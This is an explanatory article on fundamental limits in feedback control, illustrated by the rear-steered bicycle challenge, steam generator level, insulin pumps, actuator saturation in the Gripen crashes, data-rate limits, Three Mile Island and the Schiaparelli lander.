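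Even the most skilled riders could not keep the machine upright. To get it upright at all, a rider had to start with it resting on one of its side supports, steer hard enough to lift it, and try to catch it as it passed the vertical. According to an analysis of the test films, the longest anyone stayed on two wheels was about 2.5 seconds.

With a steering delay of 0.2 seconds, p × d for those poles ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so the peak of T would be at least 2.2 in the mildest case and 11 in the worst. The mildest case is no worse than balancing a one-metre stick, which people can do. Delay alone therefore doesn't explain why the motorcycle failed in every case. Steering from the rear also adds a zero.

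Suppose a bicycle is leaning left. To stay up, the rider has to move the wheels left, back under the weight. On an ordinary bicycle, turning the front wheel left does this at once. On a rear-steered bicycle, the back first has to swing out to the right, which makes the lean worse before the left turn begins to help.

In the simple model that Åström and colleagues use, the pole is p = √(g/h), where h is the height of the centre of mass. The zero is z = V/a, where V is the speed and a is the horizontal distance from the front wheel's contact point back to the centre of mass. With h at 1 metre, p is 3.1 per second at any speed. With a at half a metre, the bound depends on speed as follows:

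| Speed (metres per second) | Zero (per second) | Lowest possible peak of S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1.57 | 3.1 | no controller works |
| 2 | 4 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.9 |

A rider starting from rest must pass through the impossible speed before reaching the easy ones. In slides for a lecture also called *Bicycle Dynamics and Control*, Åström recommends getting through it quickly by leaning forward to reduce *a*, standing on the pedals to raise the centre of mass, and pedalling hard. Several students and one professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, learned to ride a rear-steered bicycle this way. Klein also built one that people could ride, with a high seat close to the front wheel.

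The bound assumes that the controller measures only the lean and acts only through the steering, so adding sensors or a second actuator can also help. Measuring both the lean and the rate of turn removes the zero, but then the machine stays upright only as long as the sensors and the steering motor work. On an ordinary bicycle, the rider acts as a second actuator by leaning, which removes the zero that makes steering start the wrong way.

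### How somebody rode the unridable bicycle

In 1986 Klein and his students built another rear-steered bicycle, which became a standard classroom example of a plant that nobody can control. Klein offered a prize for riding it 30 metres straight, around a right-angled bend, another 30 metres straight, and back again, without straying more than 90 centimetres from the line. The prize reached $5,000 by 2006. Hundreds of people tried, and some borrowed the bicycle for a month or more. One managed to stay upright, but only by riding around a car park without following a set path.

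Coller (2025), in *The right way to ride the wrong bike*, reports successfully riding a rear-steered bicycle. The analysis starts by separating the two sideways accelerations that steering produces. Turning accelerates the bicycle towards the inside of the bend, by an amount that depends on the handlebar angle and the square of the speed. Swinging the rear wheel out accelerates it in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the speed and on how fast the handlebar is moving. The turning effect is larger at high speed and the swinging effect is larger at low speed. On Klein's bicycle they cancel at about 2.1 metres per second, where z equals p.

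The rider's weight sits far back on this bicycle, so riding fast is hardly an option. Coller calculated that a rider would need to reach 5.8 metres per second before falling over to exceed the cancelling speed by as much as proved necessary on an easier bicycle.

Coller instead rode at about 1.1 metres per second, a slow walking pace, and used the swing to balance. When the bicycle leans right, the rider quickly steers left, which throws the rear wheel to the right, underneath the lean. This is the opposite of what cyclists normally learn. Balance depends on how fast the handlebar moves, while its average position over time sets the direction of travel. Coller practised for about a month on a replica and a few months later met the conditions of the challenge on the original. One of Coller's students did it within weeks.

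The ride was consistent with the pole-zero bound. At half the cancelling speed, p is twice z and the minimum peak of S is 3, which is a poor but possible margin. The minimum peak is the same at twice the cancelling speed, because swapping z and p leaves the formula unchanged. Coller dropped the assumption that z has to be larger than p, which would require the rider to go fast and steer into the lean. The theorem doesn't contain this assumption. Åström's slides list z below p/3 as acceptable, but all their riding advice is for speeds above the cancelling speed.

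Coller may also have had more information than the bound assumes. The seat is directly above the steered wheel, and Coller describes feeling the swing through it, which amounts to a second sensor.

The margin was as thin as the bound suggests. Coller had to make constant large corrections, sometimes of more than 60 degrees in a fraction of a second, and could not stay in control above about 1.6 metres per second, where the minimum peak is close to 8. Coller also could not ride slower than 0.7 metres per second, even though the minimum peak there is only 2. The bound does not account for how strongly the steering acts, which is weakly at walking pace and not at all when the bicycle is standing still.

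None of this helps the government's motorcycle. A vehicle meant for traffic can't stay at walking pace, so the contractor's advice was right.

### Water level in a nuclear steam generator

In a pressurised-water reactor, hot water from the reactor boils a second supply of water in a steam generator, and the steam drives the turbine. If the water level in the steam generator gets too low, the reactor loses part of its cooling, and if it gets too high, water can reach the turbine and damage it. The protection system shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, before either happens.

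The level shows inverse response because the boiling water is full of steam bubbles. When the controller adds cool feedwater, some of the bubbles collapse and the level drops although there is now more water, an effect engineers call *shrink*. When the turbine draws more steam, the pressure falls, the bubbles expand and the level rises although water is leaving, which is called *swell*. A controller that reacts quickly to the level alone will add water when it should cut back, and vice versa.

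At high power, controllers avoid much of the problem by also measuring the flows of steam and feedwater, which show directly whether the amount of water is rising or falling. At low power, shrink and swell are stronger and the flow meters are less accurate. Poor level control during start-up and low-power running has therefore been a well-known cause of reactor trips. The protection system makes these trips safe, but each one interrupts power generation.

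### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated system, often called an artificial pancreas, measures glucose with a sensor under the skin, calculates a dose and delivers it through a pump. Low glucose, or hypoglycaemia, is the more urgent danger because it can cause a seizure, coma or death within hours, whereas high glucose does damage over years.

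This loop is hard to control because meals affect glucose faster than insulin does. It isn't unstable in the way that a balanced stick or an X-29 is. With a steady background supply of insulin, glucose does not grow exponentially, so the e^(pd) bound doesn't apply.

*Performance Limitations Arising in Closed Loop Control of Blood Glucose* (Carrasco, Fu and colleagues, 2014) sets out the lags, using a published model fitted to real patients. The sensor sits in the fluid between cells, where glucose lags blood glucose by 10 to 20 minutes. Insulin from the pump passes from the tissue under the skin into the blood in two stages, with typical lags of 85 and 40 minutes, and then takes about another hour to act. In the model, insulin therefore acts on average about three hours after it leaves the pump. But glucose from a quickly absorbed meal can enter the blood at its highest rate after only 21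 minutes.

The pump also cannot remove insulin or raise glucose. If it delivers too much insulin, the controller can only stop the pump and wait while the earlier doses keep acting, and the user may have to eat sugar.

A simplified example shows why this makes a glucose peak unavoidable. Suppose glucose starts at 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and a meal adds 100 mg/dL over one hour. Insulin lowers glucose at a constant rate for four hours after injection, and nothing else changes glucose. Glucose must not fall below 70 mg/dL, a common threshold for hypoglycaemia.

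| Insulin given | Peak, if the dose just cancels the meal | Lowest peak that keeps glucose at 70 or above |
|---|---|---|
| One hour before the meal | 160 | 140 |
| As the meal starts | 185 | 175 |
| One hour after the meal starts | 210 | 210 |

In the middle row, all the insulin together can lower glucose by at most 140 without leaving it below 70. No more than a quarter of that insulin can have acted by the end of the first hour, when glucose peaks, so it has lowered glucose by at most 35. The peak is therefore at least 110 + 100 − 35 = 175. This holds for every schedule of doses that begins with the meal, so a cleverer algorithm can't improve on it. A larger dose would lower the peak, but the insulin still to act would then push glucose below 70.

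*A fundamental control limitation for linear positive systems* (Goodwin et al., 2015) established a limit of this kind. A "positive" system is one whose inputs cannot go below zero. *Characterisation of Optimal Responses to Pulse Inputs in the Bergman Minimal Model* (Townsend, Seron and Goodwin, 2017) extended the limit to a more realistic, nonlinear model of glucose, for a single extra dose on top of a steady background supply.

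In that model, the body removes glucose at a rate equal to the glucose level g times a factor h, which rises with the effect of insulin. Glucose enters at a rate w, from food and from the liver. At a peak or a trough the level is momentarily constant, so w = g × h, and therefore g = w/h. Dividing the peak by the trough gives

peak/trough = (w at the peak ÷ w at the trough) × (h at the trough ÷ h at the peak)

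If glucose enters the blood twice as fast at the peak as at the trough and insulin is equally effective at both moments, the peak is twice the trough. If glucose must stay at or above a floor of 70, the peak is therefore at least 140. Avoiding a peak would require insulin's effect to rise and fall in step with the absorption of food, and injected insulin is too slow for that. Townsend and colleagues calculate the timing and size of the dose that make the peak as low as possible, with glucose just touching the floor.

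This limit applies even if the controller has advance notice of the meal and a perfect model of the patient. Faster insulin would relax the limit, because less of the dose would remain to act after the meal. A second pump with glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, would also help, because the system could then correct an overdose of insulin.

### Why the systems ask about meals

A real controller also has to work for patients whose responses are poorly known. In the data that Carrasco and colleagues used, sensitivity to insulin varied about eighteenfold, and the lags varied severalfold. They estimated that a feedback loop could run at up to about 0.02 radians per minute and remain stable for everybody. The estimate gave each part of the loop a lag of 30 minutes that might really be anywhere from 10 to 50. A meal disturbs glucose at frequencies up to about 0.033 radians per minute, so a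 safe loop is too slow to counter much of the disturbance.

They then simulated a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate. One controller used only feedback, and its designers had made it cautious enough that glucose never fell below 50 mg/dL in any simulated patient. Another added *feedforward*, which means acting on information about a disturbance, in this case an announcement of the meal, before its effects show up in the measurements. Feedforward cannot make a loop unstable, because the announcement doesn't depend on anything the controller does. The table gives the average squared distance from a target of 70 mg/dL, so lower is better.

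| Simulated patient | Constant insulin | Feedback only | Feedback and announced meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 170 | 164 | 34 |
| Average over all patients | 2,285 | 1,883 | 1,829 |
| Worst case | 14,937 | 19,345 | 22,725 |

For the typical patient, feedback alone was hardly better than ignoring the meal, while announcing the meal cut the error to a fifth. Averaged across patients, however, the announcement gave almost no benefit, and in the worst case it did harm. A feedforward dose depends on the accuracy of the model used to calculate it, and this controller used the same model for every patient. Carrasco and colleagues expected that adapting the model to each patient would help most in these extreme cases, and considered this essential for a commercial product.

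The simulation also measures feedback just after a meal, when it is weakest. In a patient trial that Carrasco and colleagues cite, an automated system kept glucose only marginally closer to target than patients did themselves, but it reduced hypoglycaemic events from 6 to 2 per cent. Slow feedback is well suited to slow changes, and it can reduce or stop insulin when glucose drifts down.

Commercial systems therefore combine the two. Feedback handles the background supply, and the user announces each meal, ideally before eating, so that the pump can give a large dose early. In the simplified example, this moves the patient from the bottom row of the table towards the top. A system without announcements has to detect a meal from the rise in glucose. By then the sensor is already 10 to 20 minutes behind, and the insulin has not started to work.

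Announcing meals is a burden, and people forget to do it or misjudge the carbohydrate. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* describes a compromise in which the patient only reports that a sizeable meal is starting. The pump then gives a fixed dose, set with help from the patient's doctor, and feedback corrects for the difference between that dose and what the meal required. This loses some accuracy about the meal's size but keeps the information about its timing, which the sensor cannot supply soon enough.

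## Actuator limits: when the correction is too small or too slow

The bounds on delay and inverse response assume that the actuator delivers whatever the controller commands. Real actuators can move only so far and so fast. An actuator at either limit is in *saturation*, and a larger command has no further effect. If the plant is stable, saturation mostly delays recovery, as when an insulin pump has stopped but earlier doses have yet to wear off. If the plant is unstable, the deviation grows in the meantime, and beyond a certain size no controller can correct it.

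### The recoverable region

Let x be the deviation, p the unstable pole and u the position of the actuator, which can't go beyond U in either direction. A constant b gives the strength of the actuator's effect:

dx/dt = px + bu, with |u| ≤ U

When x is positive, the strongest available correction is −bU. The deviation shrinks only if this outweighs the growth px, which requires

x < bU/p

At exactly bU/p, full correction can only hold the deviation steady. Beyond that point, the deviation grows at an increasing rate even under full correction. The same holds in the other direction at −bU/p, so the states between −bU/p and bU/p form the *recoverable region*.

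Suppose an aircraft has an unstable pole at 2 per second, meaning that an uncorrected deviation grows at a rate of twice its current size per second. Its control surface can deflect 20 degrees, and each degree of deflection pushes the deviation back at half a degree per second, so full deflection provides 10 degrees per second of correction. That is enough to reverse any deviation smaller than 5 degrees. A deviation of 4 degrees grows at 8 degrees per second and can be corrected, but at 6 degrees the growth rate is 12 degrees per second and the aircraft is lost.

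Unlike Bode's integral, this limit applies to every controller, even a nonlinear one with perfect sensors and a perfect model, because the derivation assumes only that the controller can't push harder than U. As Stein points out, the argument also applies along each unstable direction of a larger plant, and to limits on how fast the actuator can move as well as how hard it can push.

The speed limit can matter more. Suppose the surface starts in the centre and moves at most R degrees per second. A correction that arrives t seconds late meets a deviation that has already grown by a factor of e^(pt), so it cancels only e^(−pt) times as much of the original deviation. Adding up all the corrections the surface can make gives the largest recoverable deviation:

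(bR/p²) × (1 − e^(−pU/R))

For a very fast surface this is the same as bU/p. For a slow one it is close to bR/p², so doubling the pole cuts the region to about a quarter of its size. If the controller also reacts d seconds late, the region shrinks by a further factor of e^(pd). The table continues the example with a surface speed of 40 degrees per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds.

| Unstable pole (per second) | Limit with an instant surface (degrees) | With limited speed | With limited speed and delay |
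|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Anything else that uses the actuator also shrinks the region. If countering a lopsided load already takes 15 of the 20 degrees, only 5 remain on that side for stabilisation. With a pole of 2, the limit for a surface that moves instantly falls from 5 degrees to 1.25.

### Why a speed limit acts like a sudden delay

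If a controller commands a control surface to swing A degrees each way at a frequency of w radians per second, the surface has to reach a speed of Aw degrees per second as it passes the centre. Its actuator saturates when Aw exceeds the surface's maximum speed R. At one cycle per second, a surface that can move at 60 degrees per second can follow swings of up to about 9.5 degrees each way.

For larger swings the surface falls behind. It also keeps moving in the old direction after the command has reversed, until the returning command meets it. Its motion turns from a smooth wave into a triangular one that peaks late. The geometry of the two waves gives the added lag:

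| Speed the command requires, relative to the surface's maximum | Added phase lag (degrees) | Surface movement relative to command |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 1 | 99% |
| 1.5 | 16 | 84% |
| 2 | 38 | 64% |
| 3 | 58 | 42% |

An actuator's rate limit has no visible effect until a command exceeds it. When a command calls for twice the limit, the added lag is about as large as the X-29's phase margin of 35 degrees. The control surface also moves less than the controller commands, which is a second danger for an unstable plant because its loop needs a minimum gain. Feedback then makes the lag worse, since late corrections lead to larger errors, which lead to larger commands and more lag.

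Stein demonstrated this by adding speed limits to a simulation of his prototype X-29 controller and commanding steps of increasing size. Small steps gave a normal linear response, although the simulated aircraft overshot by about 100 per cent. Larger steps made the control signal triangular, and steps only slightly larger than those made the aircraft diverge.

Small test inputs are therefore poor evidence of how a loop will respond to large ones. In a linear loop, the response to a small input predicts the response to a large one. This prediction fails once the actuator saturates, and a test that never reaches saturation can't show where it begins.

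### Oscillations with a pilot in the loop

A pilot who sees the aircraft respond late tends to push harder, then has to reverse, and may drive an oscillation. Engineers long called this a *pilot-induced oscillation*, which suggests that the pilot is at fault. The more neutral term is *pilot-involved oscillation*. Speakers at AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), a NATO meeting, argued that these oscillations are a failure of design, and that fear of blame discourages pilots from reporting them.

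A US National Research Council committee sorted these events into three categories in *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (National Academies Press). In Category I, the pilot and aircraft form an essentially linear loop, typically with too much lag or the wrong sensitivity. In Category II, a control surface also reaches its speed or position limit. Category III involves a more complicated change in the aircraft or in the pilot's behaviour, such as a switch between control modes.

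The committee found that many, and perhaps all, Category II and III events begin abruptly. An aircraft can be easy to control moments before it oscillates violently. Control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed in most of the recorded severe cases, but the committee said nobody yet understood well how this causes the oscillation. Reaching the speed limit may start some events and only worsen others. In the committee's worked example, saturation produced a sudden jump only if the pilot was already controlling so tightly that the phase margin was below 20 degrees. Such conditions are unusual, so test flights can easily miss them.

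The US Navy tested whether its F-14 fighter could still refuel in flight using a backup control system that cut the maximum speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The test team flew closer and closer to the tanker, and the aircraft handled well to within about 5 feet of the basket at the end of the fuel hose. When the F-14's refueling probe touched the basket, the aircraft began to oscillate, and it was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees before the probe came free.

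A later test, which ended in a similar departure, showed why. Until the last few feet, the pilot had been holding position relative to the tanker, where errors of about a foot were acceptable. The pilot then switched to aiming at the basket, where inches mattered, and the stick movements tripled in size. None of the earlier steps had tested this change.

The same weakness can produce either a Category I or a Category II oscillation. The first five test pilots landed the Boeing 777 without difficulty, but on a test flight in July 1994 it pitched repeatedly just after touchdown, with its elevators moving at their maximum speed. In follow-up tests, pilots who tried to hold an exact nose angle on the runway produced a small Category I oscillation. On the original landing, a jolt from the speedbrakes had turned this weakness into a Category II event.

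On 25 April 1992, a YF-22, a prototype of the American F-22 fighter, began to pitch up and down about 40 feet above a runway. Raising the landing gear had made its controls much more sensitive than the designers intended for low, slow flight. The tail surfaces were moving at their maximum rate of 60 degrees per second almost the whole time. The aircraft hit the runway after four or five oscillations, and the pilot escaped.

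### The first Gripen crash and its repair

The Gripen is an unstable Swedish fighter that diverges about half as fast as the X-29. Its computers use the same control surfaces to stabilise the aircraft and to carry out the pilot's commands, so a large enough command can leave no capacity for stabilisation.

Saab had prepared for the Gripen by flying an older fighter, the Viggen, fitted with electronic controls and made deliberately unstable. The Viggen's control surfaces never reached their speed limits in those flights. For the Gripen, Saab required a delay of less than 100 milliseconds between the pilot moving the stick and the aircraft responding, and measured 70 to 90 milliseconds in flight. These figures applied only while the control surfaces could move as fast as commanded.

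The first prototype of Saab's Gripen fighter crashed on landing on 2 February 1989. Two Saab engineers, Elgcrona and Kullberg, gave the company's account at the AGARD workshop. Turbulence from the side disturbed the aircraft, whose control laws made it very sensitive in roll. The pilot's corrections drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and an oscillation built up in roll and then in pitch. The engineers had known before the flight that the design was sensitive, but nobody had changed it in time. The pilot survived with minor injuries.

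Saab reduced the gain, so that the same stick movement produced smaller commands to the control surfaces. It also developed a measure of how close the aircraft came to the actuators' speed limit, and typically checked around 1,000 landings for each version of the control system. The fix worked for landing, and in 1993 visiting American specialists called the take-off and landing characteristics excellent. But the lower gain made the aircraft less agile at low speed, and Saab later changed the control laws to restore some of that agility.

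### What Saab knew before the second crash

A test engineer using a simulator found that a few full movements of the stick could still make the aircraft pitch up out of control. A test pilot could repeat this, though less easily, and judged the margin sufficient. According to Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the Swedish accident board's report on the second crash, Saab closed the engineer's report by ticking a box marked "No action".

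A review group at Saab also discussed the finding and argued, according to its minutes, that such stick movements were not a good measure of how the aircraft behaves when a pilot is controlling it closely. The group called for further analysis and perhaps a formal problem report, but nobody wrote the report. A similar weakness turned up in the take-off mode, and Saab dismissed it for the same reason. The pilots' manual did not mention either weakness.

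Saab also had evidence from simulated landings in turbulence that control became very demanding once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2 per cent of the time at their maximum speed, or in saturation. The test pilots had also rated the tendency to oscillate, but Saab drew no conclusion from those ratings in its report. The board later plotted them against the time spent in saturation to show that the data had been available.

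The simulator made the aircraft look safer than it was. Three test pilots moved the stick more in real landings than in simulated ones with similar turbulence. Their average activity scores were 14, 24 and 11 in flight, compared with 10, 7 and 2 in the simulator. The simulator cabin did not move, and its display of the outside world was crude.

Statens haverikommission thought it reasonable to assume that pilots would not normally fly in the way that triggered the problem, but concluded that Saab should have done a deeper analysis, given what it knew about saturation. Saab's engineers told the NATO workshop that the company had known it must solve the problem before full production, and had defined a solution some months before the second crash. Saab had kept flying the aircraft because there were few of them and it expected to control the conditions.

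### Six seconds over Stockholm

On 8 August 1993, the pilot who had survived the 1989 crash flew the first production Gripen at the Stockholm Water Festival. The aircraft was more than 10 per cent lighter than the test aircraft. Its stick moved up to 9 degrees to each side, but Saab had validated the software with a stick that moved 7 degrees. The stick also took 20 per cent less force to move than the one in a test aircraft.

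The pilot was finishing a slow, steep left turn at about 270 metres. During the turn the wing had met the air at an average angle of 21.7 degrees, above the 20-degree limit for the display. The automatic roll trim switched off above 20 degrees, as designed, so the pilot had to hold the stick 2 degrees to the right to keep the bank steady.

To level the wings, the pilot moved the stick right and slightly forward, by about the same amount as in that morning's rehearsal. Because the movement started 2 degrees further right, the stick briefly reached its stop, and the aircraft's roll acceleration was about 25 per cent higher. A function meant to keep the control surfaces away from their position limits then changed how they moved. For a moment the nose didn't drop as commanded, so the pilot pushed further forward.

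The pilot then moved the stick left to stop the roll. This correction made the surfaces move at their maximum speed, and the aircraft responded later and later. It rolled past level to 35 degrees of right bank, with the nose dropping below the horizon. The pilot pulled back hard. Because of the delay, the stabilising system was also raising the nose at that moment, and the two commands added up. The nose rose faster than the surfaces could move to stop it. Eventually the correction needed was larger than they could provide, and pushing the stick fully forward had no effect.

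The pilot lost control about 2.5 seconds after beginning to level the wings, and ejected at 6.2 seconds. The aircraft fell on the island of Långholmen. About 15 people reported injuries, most of them minor, but one woman spent around three weeks in hospital with burns.

The Gripen had a warning for when its control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed. It reached the pilot about two seconds after the surfaces reached that speed, when the pilot could no longer control the aircraft. One of those seconds was a delay that the designers had added to every warning to reduce false alarms, without analysing its effect on each one. A few months earlier, evaluation pilots had recommended toning down or removing this warning because they found it distracting and noticed no loss of handling when it came on.

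According to Saab's analysis, the effective delay between stick and pitch response rose from under 100 milliseconds to about 800. If the pole was about 3 per second, half the X-29's, a deviation would grow by a factor of 1.35 in 100 milliseconds and by a factor of 11 in 800. The linear bound on T doesn't strictly apply to a saturated loop, but these factors give an idea of how much harder the task became.

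The first redesign made saturation less likely in the situation that caused the first crash, but pilots could still command more than the control surfaces could deliver. Making the aircraft more agile later made that limit easier to reach again. The board concluded that every Gripen had the same flaw, which only needed something to trigger it. In simulations after the crash, the aircraft could also go out of control at wing angles well below 20 degrees.

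### Making the surface reverse on time

Saab's next solution dealt with the lag directly. An ordinary speed limiter moves the surface toward the commanded position, so a surface that has fallen behind keeps going the wrong way after the stick reverses. A *phase-compensating rate limiter* reverses the surface when the command reverses, even if the surface has not reached the commanded position.

The German aerospace centre DLR had tested this idea in flight in 1992, on an aircraft that can imitate the handling of others. The pilot got into an oscillation with the ordinary limiter but not with the new one. Hanke (1998), in *Phase compensation*, likewise identified the extra lag during saturation as the main cause of these instabilities.

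A surface that only copied the direction of the command would end up in the wrong place. Suppose the command jumps from 0 to 20 degrees while the surface reaches only 6, and the command then eases back to 10. A surface that copies the 10-degree reversal ends at −4 degrees. The patent *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system* describes a circuit for managing this error. The circuit measures the difference between the speed-limited and unlimited signals, passes it through a stable filter and subtracts the result from the incoming command. The filter lets old differences fade, so the surface gradually returns to the commanded position.

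*Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) describes limiters placed in the software ahead of the hydraulics to keep the hydraulics from saturating. Flight International reported that the new software had 11 filters covering pitch, roll and yaw, and that Saab completed initial trials of the software in 30 flights.

Saab found that the limiter made the aircraft respond less to a sudden stick movement, which reduced its agility, and the designers also had to allow for noise at around 10 cycles per second. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) reports that such limiters recover much of the lost phase but leave a small temporary error in the surface's position after rapid reversals. They help a pilot or controller stay inside the recoverable region, but they don't enlarge it, because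 they can't make a surface move faster.

### Enlarging the region, or staying inside it

The formula for the recoverable region shows how much each hardware change enlarges it. With a pole of 4 and no delay, the limit in the earlier example was 1.1 degrees. Doubling the surface's maximum deflection raises the limit only to 1.2 degrees, because the surface takes too long to reach the larger deflection. Doubling the surface's speed raises it to 1.6 degrees, and halving the pole raises it to 3.2.

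Making the airframe less unstable therefore helps most in this example, but it gives up some of the efficiency and agility for which designers choose instability. Faster actuators need more hydraulic power, which adds considerable weight and cost on large aircraft. *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (2008) gives this as a reason to use compensation instead.

The remaining option is to limit the commands. Statens haverikommission visited the French authorities responsible for the Rafale, an unstable fighter of the same generation. Their rule was that a pilot's commands must never take the aircraft to its limits, and that the stabilising system must always have enough authority left, even if it has to ignore the pilot. Engineers recorded how pilots moved the controls in a simulator and replayed those movements across the full range of flight conditions.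 Wherever a control surface came close to a physical limit, they restricted the command in software. The French accepted the loss of peak performance and trusted the method enough to plan no spin tests.

Limiting commands does not stop gusts or other disturbances from pushing an aircraft towards the edge of the region. Designers therefore also have to check that the actuators can still recover the aircraft after the worst disturbance they expect.

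## Sensing limits: what the controller cannot see, or sees too late

A fast, strong actuator helps only if the controller has enough information to push in the right direction. Control theorists have calculated the minimum information needed to stabilize an unstable plant, and it is surprisingly little. Accident investigators usually find that the controller had far more data than that, but that the data were late, wrong or irrelevant.

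### One bit per doubling

In the early 2000s Nair and Evans, and also Tatikonda and Mitter, proved versions of the *data-rate theorem*. A controller can stabilise a linear plant only if information about the plant reaches it at a rate R, in bits per second, that satisfies

R > (sum of the unstable poles) / ln 2

As in Bode's integral, only the real part of a complex pole matters. *Infimum Data Rates for Stabilising Markov Jump Linear Systems* (Nair, Dey and Evans, 2003) describes the minimum data rate as the smallest rate at which information can circulate in a stable feedback loop. This theorem applies to all controllers, not just the linear ones that Bode's integral covers.

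To see why, suppose the plant has one unstable pole p, and the controller knows only that the deviation lies somewhere in an interval of width w. The actuator can shift the interval towards zero but can't narrow it. In one second the interval widens by a factor of e^p. A message of R bits can single out one of 2^R equal parts of the interval, so at best it divides the width by 2^R. The interval therefore shrinks only if 2^R > e^p, which means R > p/ln 2. For plants with several unstable directions, Gupta and Murray apply the same argument in their lecture notes to the volume of the region where the state might be.

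The X-29 has an unstable pole of 6 per second, so the minimum data rate is 6/0.693, or about 8.7 bits per second. An uncorrected deviation doubles every 0.116 seconds, so the controller needs slightly more than one yes-or-no answer per doubling.

Gupta and Murray note that any rate above the minimum is enough for stability, and that only the long-run average matters. But a loop that runs close to the minimum performs very badly. In an idealised calculation where disturbances add an amount D to the uncertainty during each doubling time, two bits per doubling hold the uncertainty to 2D. With 1.1 bits it rises to about 15D, and with 1.01 bits to about 145D. A real actuator would probably reach its limits long before that.

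An imperfect model of the plant raises the minimum data rate needed to stabilize it. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that this rate depends on how uncertain the plant's parameters are, as well as on how unstable the plant is.

Noise can make the requirement stricter still. Tatikonda and Mitter (2004), in *Control Over Noisy Channels*, derived a necessary condition for stabilisation over a large class of noisy channels. Engineers normally rate such a channel by its Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry messages almost without error if the receiver can wait indefinitely. But a controller can't wait, because a mistake about an old reading keeps growing until the controller corrects it. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, by Sahai and Mitter, therefore uses a stricter measure,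 which requires the chance of an uncorrected mistake to fall faster than the mistake grows.

For example, suppose a sensor sends an exact reading once per doubling time, but some readings get lost at random. An exact reading contains unlimited information, so the channel's capacity is infinite. Each lost reading lets the deviation double, which quadruples its square. If a quarter or more get lost, the average squared deviation grows without limit.

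### Why other defects matter first

At 12 bits per reading, the X-29's 40 updates a second would carry 480 bits per second. That is about 55 times the theoretical minimum for stabilising the aircraft, yet its stability margins were still thin. Balancing a 10-centimetre stick takes about 14 bits per second in theory, but people can't do it even though their eyes supply far more than that.

Delay is one reason, and the data-rate theorem ignores it. A high-definition video of that stick contains millions of bits per second, but if it arrived half a second late, any error would have grown about 140-fold by then. Accuracy also matters, since a sensor can send wrong readings at a high data rate. So does the choice of variable, as when a person balancing a stick watches its midpoint instead of its top. The theorem requires no information for a stable plant, but such a plant can still cause a disaster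 if its operators misread it.

### Three Mile Island: the light showed the command

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. With less heat leaving the reactor, its pressure rose. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, once the pressure had dropped, but it stuck open and reactor coolant escaped through it.

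The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the control room's indicator light for the valve showed only that a signal had been sent to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was closed. The leak continued for about two hours and 22 minutes, until they shut a second valve in the same line.

According to the President's Commission, the plant had installed the light as a safety improvement after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The channel had enough capacity, since reporting whether a valve is open or closed takes only one bit. But its designers had connected it to the input side of the actuator, so the light showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position.

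The operators also had no direct measurement of how much water covered the reactor core. As with the reactivity margin at Chernobyl, they had to infer it. They relied on the water level in the pressuriser, which is normally a good guide. With the relief valve open at the top, steam formed lower in the system and pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level rose while the reactor was losing coolant. A few minutes into the accident, the operators cut back the emergency cooling pumps to keep the system from overfilling, when it actually needed more water.

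Other instruments contradicted the light. BTW Media lists hotter pipes downstream of the valve, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling drainage sump and falling coolant pressure. But a leak had been heating those pipes before the accident, so the operators did not treat the heat as a sign that the valve was open.

Two more lights in the control room correctly showed that valves were blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators, but nobody noticed the lights. According to the commission's report, as quoted by the American Institute of Physics, a yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and no one knows why the operator missed the other. The operators opened the valves after eight minutes.

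About half of the core melted. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) reports no deaths or injuries and puts the cost at $973 million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission afterwards required plants to show the actual position of relief valves and to have instruments that show how close the coolant is to boiling and whether the core has enough water.

### Schiaparelli: the altitude was negative

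Sensors saturate as actuators do. Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after its rotation sensor reached its maximum reading. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, gives the inquiry board's findings, including this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute deploys, and the lander starts to swing faster than the sensor can measure |
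| 14:46:03 | The lander drops its front heat shield |
| 14:46:19 | The radar altimeter switches on and measures distance correctly |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts to use the radar, after more than five seconds of failed consistency checks |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its parachute |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 kilometres above the ground |
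| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the surface at about 150 metres per second |

The lander calculated its orientation by adding up its measured rotation over time. When the rotation exceeded the sensor's range, the sensor set a warning flag. While the flag was set, the software treated the lander as still turning in one direction at the maximum measurable rate. The lander was actually swinging back and forth about two and a half times a second.

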